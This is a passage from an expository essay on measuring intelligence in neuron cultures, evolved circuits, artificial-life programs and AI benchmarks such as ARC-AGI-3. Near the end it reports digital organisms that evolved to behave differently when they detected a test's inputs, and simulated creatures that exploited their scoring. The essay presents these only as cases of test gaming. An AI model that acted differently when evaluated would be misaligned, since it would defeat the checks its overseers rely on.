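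This makes it less likely that signals about the ball were enough to cause the improvement. But the first two groups also differed in how much stimulation they received, and strong random pulses might change the behaviour of neurons whatever the paddle does. A better control would record the pulses from one culture's game and play them to a second culture. The second culture would get the same stimulation but couldn't learn from it, because its own hits and misses wouldn't affect the pulses. Kagan and colleagues recommend future experiments with stimulation disconnected from the game.

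The researchers had already found one false alarm of their own. In early trials, control chips without any cells seemed to perform better than they should have. The researchers suspected that the electrodes were picking up the computer's own pulses and counting them as neural activity, so information about the ball could reach the paddle without passing through a neuron. Their first filter failed, but ignoring all readings whenever the computer sent a pulse worked much better. The equipment had been supplying part of the answer, as Hans's questioners had.

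The study has two other limitations. The researchers did not assign sessions to conditions at random, and they knew which condition they were running, although they hid the labels where possible before the final analysis. The improvement also didn't reliably last from one session to the next. The cultures seemed to start again each time, which the researchers thought unsurprising for cells from the cortex.

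### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper's title attracted as much attention as the experiment. Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, but many readers would take the word to mean having experiences. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* avoids the word "sentience" because of this confusion, and cites DishBrain as a case where it was used without implying consciousness.

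The following year, thirty neuroscientists challenged the study's central claim that a layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour, in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They argued that the negative reaction among scientists was legitimate. When the study appeared, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre had called it "super cool" but unsurprising, and described the results as simple responses of neural circuits.

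In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) denied trying to oversell the work or create a media stir. They said they had used "sentience" as a technical term, just as "surprise" in their theory means a quantity of information rather than a feeling. They pointed out that researchers had counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence, many of which fitted their use of the word. They conceded that their introduction had left out earlier work that Balci and colleagues cited, and they proposed that future papers include glossaries.

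This answers the criticism that the words had no defined meaning, but readers can still take a title in its ordinary sense even when the text defines its terms. The reply also contains no new measurements. Even if both sides had agreed to drop the word "sentience", they would still have needed to know whether the neurons improved because of the effects of their actions.

### Cultured neurons after DishBrain

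A material without any cells soon did something similar. In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) connected a soft, water-filled gel to Pong. Electrical pulses to the gel marked the ball's position, and the concentration of charged particles in different parts of the gel controlled the paddle. An electric field moves these particles quickly, but they spread out again much more slowly, so the gel keeps a trace of earlier pulses. Strong and colleagues report that the gel's play improved over time and that control experiments supported this.

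The gel shows that a system can get better at Pong because of a fairly simple physical memory, though it doesn't show that the neurons worked in the same way. Anyone who counts improvement at the game as intelligence has to call the gel intelligent too. A more demanding test would wait until halfway through a session and then swap the two areas that move the paddle. If a culture learned to use the new arrangement, it would be reaching the same end by different means. The main DishBrain experiments kept the arrangement fixed.

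Other members of the DishBrain team have continued the work. According to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review, Khajehnejad and colleagues found that cultured neurons learned faster than deep reinforcement learning when both had little training. Deep reinforcement learning trains an artificial neural network by rewarding successful actions. Habibollahi and colleagues found that cultures moved closer to criticality, a state between order and disorder, while they played, but feedback was still necessary for learning. Khajehnejad and Habibollahi both co-wrote the 2022 paper, so neither study is an independent replication. Another review, *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control*, still lists measurable learning and reproducible results among the goals the field needs to achieve.

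Stronger evidence that training matters came from a different laboratory in February 2026. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Ash Robbins and others at the University of California, Santa Cruz gave mouse brain organoids, clumps of brain tissue about the size of a peppercorn, the task of keeping a pole upright on a moving virtual cart. Organoids whose training adapted to their performance had a success rate of 46%, compared with 4.5% for organoids with random training, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026).

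This comparison comes closer to the control that DishBrain lacked. Both groups received training signals, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to stimulation alone. But in adaptive training a program responds to the organoid's performance, and that program may be doing some of the problem-solving. An experimenter could check by switching off the training and testing the organoid on its own, perhaps with a pole of a different length. According to Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game*, the organoids didn't retain the skill for long. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* describes the result as a proof of concept, still far from a working biological computer.

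In a 2026 video, Cortical Labs showed human neurons on its newer machine, the CL1, controlling a player in Doom, a shooting game set in a three-dimensional maze. The player could turn, shoot and look for enemies. Sean Cole, an independent developer, had set this up in about a week. Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’* reports that the neurons did better than random firing but still often lost. According to Futurism's *Researchers Get Human Brain Cells Running Doom*, Steve Furber, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, said that nobody fully understands how the neurons play or how they know what is expected of them.

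Random firing is a weak comparison for such a system because software translates the game into electrical pulses and the neurons' signals into moves, and this translation may itself contribute to the score. The company could test how much the neurons contribute by keeping all the software running and replacing the neurons' signals with a recording from another game.

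## Whether intelligence can be measured without a human yardstick

People invented Pong, Doom and the pole-balancing task, so a culture of neurons that failed at all three might still be good at something nobody had tried. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on anyone's choice of task. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define an agent's intelligence as its success across every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones.

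### Every computable environment

Legg and Hutter condensed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers into a single one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They made this definition precise using reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action.

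In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. With biased coins, an intelligent agent would notice the bias and change its guess. The agent always aims to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so the aim can amount to winning a game or solving a puzzle.

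The formula for universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum has one term for each environment μ in the set E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of agent π (Υ is the Greek capital upsilon) |
| π | The agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions |
| μ | An environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history |
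| E | All environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of its shortest program on a chosen reference machine |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit |

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weights to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next number is 58. IQ tests treat 10 as correct because its rule is simpler, and an agent that prefers simpler rules will tend to do well where simple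 environments carry most of the weight.

The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, gives another reason to use many environments. He shows that for any agent in any single deterministic environment, a second agent could get the same total reward by repeating the first one's actions and ignoring everything it observes. The robot with a memorised route across a room is an agent of this kind.

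Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric", because it relies on computation rather than on the abilities of any species or culture. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so they suggest that people might not do especially well in complex environments compared with some learning algorithms.

How an agent works makes no difference to its score. A huge table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it earned enough reward, and so would an evolved program that nobody understood. Legg and Hutter also leave out the amount of computing an agent does, although Minsky thought that speed distinguishes intelligence. They argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But an agent that needs a lot of experience will lose reward while it learns, so the measure favours fast learners.

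### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there were only two environments. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B's is 0.3 in the first and 0.8 in the second.

| Weights of the two environments | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76 | 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.34 | 0.06 + 0.64 = 0.70 |

Neither agent has changed, but swapping the weights reverses their ranking. A is ahead whenever the first environment has more than half the weight.

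The weights depend on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Shortening a program by two bits makes its weight four times as large. The swap would therefore happen if a different machine made the first environment's program two bits longer and the second's two bits shorter.

Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching computers changes complexity by at most the length of that program. A 20-bit program hardly matters for a string of a million bits, but it can change an environment's weight in an agent's score by a factor of about a million. Alexander points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost all of an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex.

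Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for a record of a million coin tosses. One can build a second machine that prints this record when its program is a single 0. If the program begins with 1, the machine ignores that digit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine can still compute everything the ordinary machine can, and other programs are only one bit longer, but the random record is now one of the simplest things it can produce.

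### Heaven and hell

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a similar trick to undermine the ranking of agents. It examines AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter designed, which gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed.

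In the proof, Leike and Hutter find out which action AIXI takes first, then describe an environment in which that action leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. Any other first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always the maximum. In their version of the measure, all scores lie between 0 and 1, so an agent scores 0 in this environment if it goes to hell and 1 if it goes to heaven.

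A suitable reference machine can give this one environment 99% of the weight and divide the remaining 1% among all environments in their old proportions. Every environment still has some weight, so the new weights satisfy the definition. AIXI's first action sends it to hell, where it gets no reward, so it earns nothing from the 99%. Even if it did perfectly everywhere else, it could score at most 0.01. An agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards. Leike and Hutter can push AIXI's score as close to zero as they like by raising the 99% closer to 100%.

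The same environment can make an agent that never does anything look highly intelligent. If doing nothing on the first turn leads to heaven and everything else leads to hell, that agent scores at least 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.

Leike and Hutter prove that any computable policy can come this close to the maximum. They use a subtler environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The policy has to be computable so that the environment can check whether the agent is following it. They call the resulting weights a "dogmatic prior", because an agent that uses them will stick to the policy to avoid losing all future reward, unless it expects almost no reward from the policy. For example, suppose an agent earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly in a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the policy gets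 only every third digit right. AIXI with this dogmatic prior would follow the policy and do worse than random guessing.

### Whether bad machines can be ruled out

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter had accepted that the choice of machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents that could cope with many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, add that AIXI would score well on any machine if it could first practise on sample environments from that machine.

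Practice would solve the problem raised by the first theorem, because AIXI would try a different first action after a few visits to hell. But practice would not lower the score of the agent that does nothing. Both agents would score near the maximum, so the measure would fail to distinguish the best possible learner from one that never acts.

Contrived machines are also hard to define in general. One proposal accepts only machines that can imitate an ordinary machine, and that an ordinary machine can imitate, using short translation programs. This would exclude Müller's machine, because an ordinary machine can imitate it only if the translation includes the million coin tosses. The proposal works less well against a dogmatic prior. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, a machine that leaves 1% of the weight for ordinary environments needs only about seven extra bits to run ordinary programs.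 The translation in the other direction gets longer with the complexity of the policy, so it is short for a simple policy such as doing nothing. Someone would also have to choose which ordinary machine to compare others with.

Müller tried to avoid this choice by weighting each machine according to how easily other machines imitate it. He imagined a random walk in which each universal computer, fed random digits, ends up imitating another. Contrived machines are hard to imitate, so the walk should seldom reach them. If the share of time spent at each machine settled in the long run, those shares would provide natural weights.

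Müller proved that the probabilities in a random walk between machines that imitate each other never settle down. There is an endless chain of machines, each of which almost always goes on to imitate the next, so a walk that enters the chain may never come back. He compares this to a computer virus. He found that the method works for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set. He also argues that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine will fail, because anyone can consistently rename the strings that computers produce. The renamed strings will have different complexities, and nothing in the mathematics shows which names are right.

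Alexander replaces the weights with a vote, in which each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more in it. If the number of environments is finite, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that under any method meeting two reasonable conditions, a single environment determines the result of every comparison. With infinitely many environments, other methods exist, but each requires a rule about which groups of environments count as a majority. Logicians have proved that nobody can write down a specific rule of this kind. Alexander therefore leaves the rule unspecified, and his method can't score real agents.

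Legg and Hutter's measure is therefore less free of human judgement than they claim. Their formula doesn't refer to people, but people have to choose the reference machine, and they will probably prefer one on which familiar problems are simple. This particularly affects evolved systems, because the rules of a simulated world might take thousands of bits to describe in an ordinary programming language, so a system adapted to that world would get little credit for its abilities. Legg and Veness mention that a reference machine could resemble the real world. The makers of an evolved system could similarly base one on the world in which the system evolved.

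### What happened when researchers ran such tests

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, but researchers have built tests that approximate it. An early one, the C-test, asks for the next or missing letter in a sequence. After *a, d, g, j* the answer is *m*, and after *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* it is *g*, because the letters alternate between *a, z, y, x* and *a, c, e, g*. The test rates each question's difficulty using a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity that also takes running time into account. Legg and Hutter object that the test only requires the person or program to observe a pattern, not to act.

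Legg and Veness built a test in which agents act in environments defined by random programs. They wrote these programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, after adding a ninth that produces random values. Short programs come up more often by chance, so simpler environments automatically get more weight. They also ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed. A random agent therefore averages zero, as does an agent that does nothing, since reversing the rewards doesn't change its actions.

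Legg and Veness then tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that ignored its observations and then three versions of a standard learning method, while a practical approximation of AIXI scored highest. In shorter runs the approximation of AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly. Changing details of the machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape, didn't change the results much. This supports the idea that a simple machine will usually give sensible results, although they acknowledge that this is only one data point. The test also covered only agents that people had designed to collect rewards.

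Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave the same test to people and a program in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011). They simplified a design from *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010). The player moved among three to nine cells. Two other characters, called Good and Evil, followed a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards in the cells. The player could see every cell but had to work out which character was which. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull and crossbones would have revealed which character was Evil.

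Twenty students and staff from a university department took the test of seven exercises and 350 moves. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. It averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, while the expected score for random moves is zero. The difference between the program and the people was not statistically significant. With so few people, the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.09 for the program to a lead of about 0.05 for the people.

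The comparison favoured the program in some ways. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations of the program's settings on environments of this kind and kept the best. Legg and Veness suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. But people could use what they learned in one exercise in the next, while the program started afresh each time.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the result did not reflect the real difference in intelligence, and that their test was probably not general enough. They are very likely right, but they concluded this because they already believed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Legg and Veness likewise judged their test by whether it ranked agents in the expected order. This is a reasonable way to check a new test, like checking a new thermometer in boiling water. But nobody knows where to expect an unfamiliar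 evolved system to rank. If one scored higher than people, researchers would have to decide whether they had found an intelligent system or another flaw in the test.

### Choosing the human scope

The AI researcher François Chollet instead makes people the standard. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, relative to a stated scope of tasks. Efficiency is roughly the difficulty of the new tasks divided by the knowledge the system started with plus the experience it needed. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 rounds and the other after a million, the one that needed 100 rounds is more intelligent. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

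Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence must state its scope because no learner is better than others at every possible problem. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, all methods do equally well on average when every problem counts the same. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they give simple environments more weight. But choosing those weights also sets a scope, as the heaven-and-hell proof shows. Chollet openly chooses the human scope because people understand and care about the tasks in it.

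A machine passes the Turing test if judges who exchange written messages with it can't tell it from a person. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French used an analogy to show how narrow a human standard can be. He imagined islanders whose only flying animals are seagulls, and who decide that a machine can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats would fail this test even though they fly.

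French argued that the Turing test has the same fault, because a judge can ask questions that only someone with human experience would answer in the usual way. One of his examples is whether "Flugblogs" would be a good name for a breakfast cereal. People answer using associations built up over a lifetime, so the judge would be able to identify an intelligent being that had not lived a similar life. The test could therefore detect human-like intelligence but miss other kinds.

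Chollet's approach avoids much of this problem because a system can learn a human task efficiently without behaving like a human. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which includes making similar mistakes. They also found that tests meant to measure likeness to people may not do so. When they gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests, mostly about social and moral judgements, participants agreed with the official answers only about 70% of the time on average. In a task about whether remarks were supportive, participants agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

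### A game for a system without a screen

ARC-AGI-3, the latest test from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve every game.

AI models improved at these games very quickly. The best score was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation later reported a verified score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). It then reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026), using its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's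 own features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

ARC tests are meant to require only basic knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that agents have goals. Minsky expected any problem-solver with limited resources to arrive at some of the same ideas. If he was right, such a test might also suit some minds very unlike human ones, provided they could perceive the grid and had a reason to try.

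The lizard pattern meets neither condition. It has no input for a picture of the game, nothing it does counts as pressing a button, and it gains nothing by winning. It would score zero, the same as a stone, even though it can regrow a missing piece of its body. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, treating the zero as evidence that the lizard lacks intelligence would be auxiliary oversight.

Legg and Hutter's measure has the same difficulty, because it also requires observations, actions and a reward that the agent tries to increase. They compare rewards to the food that experimenters give animals, which can't be told the task. They admit that an animal may fail because it hasn't learned what the task is rather than because it can't do it. With an evolved system, an experimenter may not even know what would serve as a reward. Alexander notes that his comparison does not apply directly to weather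 systems or stars, and that someone would first have to devise an agent whose actions came from the system's behaviour.

An experimenter could build an adapter for an evolved system. In Gregor and Besse's simulation, for instance, software could turn a game's picture into a pattern of energy on the grid, treat the networks' movements as button presses, and supply extra energy for progress in the game. But the adapter might contribute to the score, as the software that connected neurons to Doom might have done. Astra's two scores show how much the connection can matter, even for a model built to use computers. A low score would be even harder to interpret, because another adapter might have revealed the ability.

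It may be better to keep Chollet's idea of efficiency but drop the human scope. Gregor and Besse's networks gain energy by moving. An experimenter could change the rules so that they gain it only by moving in certain directions, then count how many steps the population took to recover. Repeating this with other changes would show whether the population adapted faster with experience. The experimenter would still choose the changes, but the test would take place in the networks' own world and involve energy they can already use.

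## What evolved and grown systems have turned out to be like

Researchers have evolved circuits, robots and programs since the early 1990s. In some experiments they set a task and could tell when a system had succeeded, even if they couldn't explain how. Open-ended experiments had no set task, so researchers first had to decide what was worth noticing.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1997) describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 grid. A string of 1,800 bits set what each of the 100 cells did and how it exchanged signals with its neighbours.

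The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy for a circuit with a clock, which can time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. One wave of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, more than 200,000 times as long as a cell takes to respond, and many people thought the task was impossible.

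Thompson started with 50 random strings. For each one, the computer set up the circuit, played it ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored it on the difference between its average outputs for each tone. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best produced a constant 5 volts, and its score came from noise. By generation 650 the circuits had clearly improved, and by about generation 4,100 the best one's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, mostly spent playing tones.

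To find out which cells mattered, Thompson used a program that fixed cells' outputs at a constant value, one at a time, and kept each change if the circuit still worked. The circuit used only 32 cells. Some cells had no connection through which they could influence the output, but fixing them still made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. He later explained much of how the circuit works, but did not identify the physical effect that lets it time a wave.

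The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. During evolution, the chip's temperature had stayed within about five degrees of 31°C. When Thompson heated it to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady and briefly pulsed to the wrong voltage. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. However, another member of the final population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. By James's criterion, which requires reaching a fixed end by varying means, the evolving population did better than the circuit because it could find another way to tell the tones apart.

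### Success for unexpected reasons

The makers of a circuit can also be wrong about what it does. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady rate, from ten transistors. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Transistors rarely form an oscillator by chance, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give evolution a starting point. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator that reached the target.

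Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they didn't oscillate steadily. They were using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The waves happened to be regular enough during the two thousandths of a second that the scoring program measured. Like Clever Hans, the horse that read its questioners' movements, the circuits lacked the ability they seemed to have but had another that people overlooked at first.

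Layzell's circuits used other parts of the laboratory too. In earlier experiments, circuits stopped working when he disconnected the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because electricity had been flowing through it. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced such a radio, because the programmer decides in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit. A simulated circuit cannot evolve to receive radio waves unless the simulation includes them.

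Simulations have surprised their makers in other ways. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 stories of such surprises, chosen from 90 that researchers submitted. Most such stories had spread only by word of mouth, because researchers tended to regard the surprises as faults to correct. In one well-known case, Karl Sims selected virtual creatures for speed, hoping they would learn to walk. Some instead evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, moving fast as they fell.

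Charles Ofria wanted to prevent mutations from making self-copying programs copy faster, so he tested every new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population rose anyway. Ofria discovered that his test always supplied the same inputs, and that some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When he varied the inputs, programs evolved that did the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population.

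These programs could survive with a fixed response to certain inputs, without understanding that they were in a test, because Ofria's procedure removed every program that was fast there. Repeating the test would have kept producing the same wrong answer. Ofria noticed the problem because he also had measurements from outside the test.

In all these cases, the mechanism was unfamiliar but someone had set the task. Nobody overlooked the tone circuit's success, because Thompson had built a machine to check for it. This supports the view that people can recognise an ability without understanding how it works. But a score measures only the ability that somebody chose to test. Layzell discovered the radio and Ofria discovered the test-dependent copying because a second measurement disagreed with the first. Without a second measurement, an ability that nobody was testing for could easily go unnoticed,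 and it would then be missing from Lehman and colleagues' collection.

### Tierra and its parasites

Thomas Ray set no task in Tierra, an artificial world he built around 1990. Its inhabitants are short programs that compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first one by hand, using 80 instructions, and it only copied itself, with occasional errors. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that its descendants diversified and developed parasitism and symbiosis. The parasites were shorter programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used a neighbour's. Later programs exploited the parasites by diverting their processor time.

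Ray was an ecologist, so he already knew about parasites before he saw one in Tierra. He could also read the programs and see which program's instructions each one was using. An observer without either advantage might have seen only shorter and longer programs.

It is less clear whether Tierra went on to produce anything more sophisticated. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of programs from a run of six billion instructions. He defined two programs as equivalent if they behaved identically when paired with each of the others. He then estimated how much of each program mattered to its behaviour. A simple version of his measure counts the positions where changing the instruction could change the behaviour.

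The programs became much longer, reaching 526 instructions, but not more complex. One of the earliest had 80 instructions, 62 of which mattered, while a much later one had 397, of which only 28 mattered. Researchers did find increasing complexity in Avida, a similar world, but they had rewarded programs with extra processor time for completing a series of arithmetic tasks.

Standish acknowledges that the result depends heavily on what counts as behaviour. He compared programs in pairs, but some parasites in Tierra could reproduce only by cooperating with others of their kind. His method could detect how these parasites affected a victim and one another, but not the three-way interaction between two parasites and a victim.

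### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra began with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether such programs could arise without a hand-written ancestor. Their experiments usually started with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In their main programming language, only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. These instructions could move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a section of code.

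In each round of one experiment, a computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and then separated the halves. A program could therefore overwrite itself or its partner. Nobody scored the results, but in about 40% of runs a self-copying program took over the population within 16,000 rounds.

The researchers needed a way to detect such a takeover without reading 131,072 programs. They used a measure called high-order entropy,

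*H* − *K*/*n*,

where *H* is the Shannon entropy of the individual bytes, *n* is the number of bytes in the population, and *K* is its Kolmogorov complexity. They estimated *K* from the size of a compressed file. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits each and can't be compressed, so the measure is 8 − 8 = 0. If the population consists of copies of one program with 64 different byte values, the entropy is 6 bits per byte but the file shrinks to almost nothing, so the measure is close to 6. It returns to zero if every byte is the same.

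A single copier among 131,072 programs barely affects this measure. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed one hand-written copier in a random population and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Copiers took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of the runs. A copier can easily land second in a pair, where the first program may overwrite it. The measure would have missed most copiers that appeared and soon died out.

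In *BFF* (2026), Knierim, Versari and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2024 paper, therefore built a detector for individual programs that copy themselves. The detector runs a program next to random bytes, places the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and continues this way for five steps. It repeats this in several separate chains and classifies the program as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survive.

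They used the detector to re-examine a central claim of the 2024 paper, that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. They compared an interacting population with programs that they generated at random:

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before a copier appeared |
|---|---|
| Interacting population | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
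| Random bytes, in the proportions that an interacting population writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two pointers exactly one program's length apart. With the right mixture of bytes, random sampling finds copiers faster than interaction does. This comparison somewhat favours random sampling, because the researchers chose the last two mixtures knowing what a copier needs. When all bytes were equally likely, random sampling was about six times slower than interaction. But it was faster when it used the byte proportions measured in an interacting population, so interaction is not an unusually powerful way of searching.

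Knierim and colleagues also tested the idea that copiers can't emerge unless smaller pieces of copied code combine into larger ones. They cancelled every interaction that took this process beyond a set limit. Copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over. Someone watching only the compressed size of the population would have missed them.

The new detector can also produce false negatives and false positives. It misses programs that copy themselves into a shifted position, and it can give a high score to one repetitive program that shifts by two bytes with each copy and eventually destroys its own copying code.

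Whether copiers appear also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with just one instruction, and saw no copiers after billions of runs. Copiers are possible in SUBLEQ, and when the researchers put one in by hand, it often took over. But the shortest they could write was 60 bytes long, which is probably too long to arise by chance. The absence of copiers in such an experiment might therefore reflect the language more than how evolution works in general.

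Self-copying is also a very limited ability. A copier overwrites whatever is next to it, and these experiments did not test whether it could find another way to reproduce if someone blocked the usual one.

### Deciding what is interesting

Self-copying is easy to define, but a researcher who wants to find anything interesting needs a broader measure, and there is no standard one. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) lists definitions of open-ended evolution that variously require new forms, new adaptations or increasing complexity.

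Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed rewarding novelty itself. In their method, novelty search, a candidate's score is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ),

the average distance between its behaviour *x* and the *k* most similar behaviours μᵢ in the population and an archive of earlier candidates. They tried it on a simulated robot in a maze, using the robot's final position as its behaviour. If the two nearest earlier robots had stopped 3 and 5 metres away, for example, a new robot would score 4. In a difficult maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the exit succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs, because the direct route led to dead ends. Novelty search succeeded in 39.

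This is impressive for a method that doesn't reward reaching the exit. But the experimenters still decided that only the final position mattered, so a robot that found an ingenious new route to a spot already reached would count as a repetition.

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues introduced a newer method, ASAL, in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024). It leaves the judgement to CLIP, a neural network trained on a vast number of pictures and captions from the internet. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, and things that people would describe similarly get similar lists. ASAL can search for an artificial world whose picture matches a written description, one that keeps producing pictures unlike its earlier ones, or a collection of worlds that look as different as possible. It found previously unknown patterns in Lenia, a smooth relative of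 the Game of Life, and in Boids, a simulation of flocking.

Kumar and colleagues value CLIP because it roughly captures what people find interesting, which pixel-by-pixel comparison does not. This is also a weakness when looking for unfamiliar intelligence, because CLIP may give almost the same numbers to two states of a world that differ in a way human pictures and captions never distinguish. ASAL also requires a picture, so it would miss any change in the numbers that don't set the lizard's colour.

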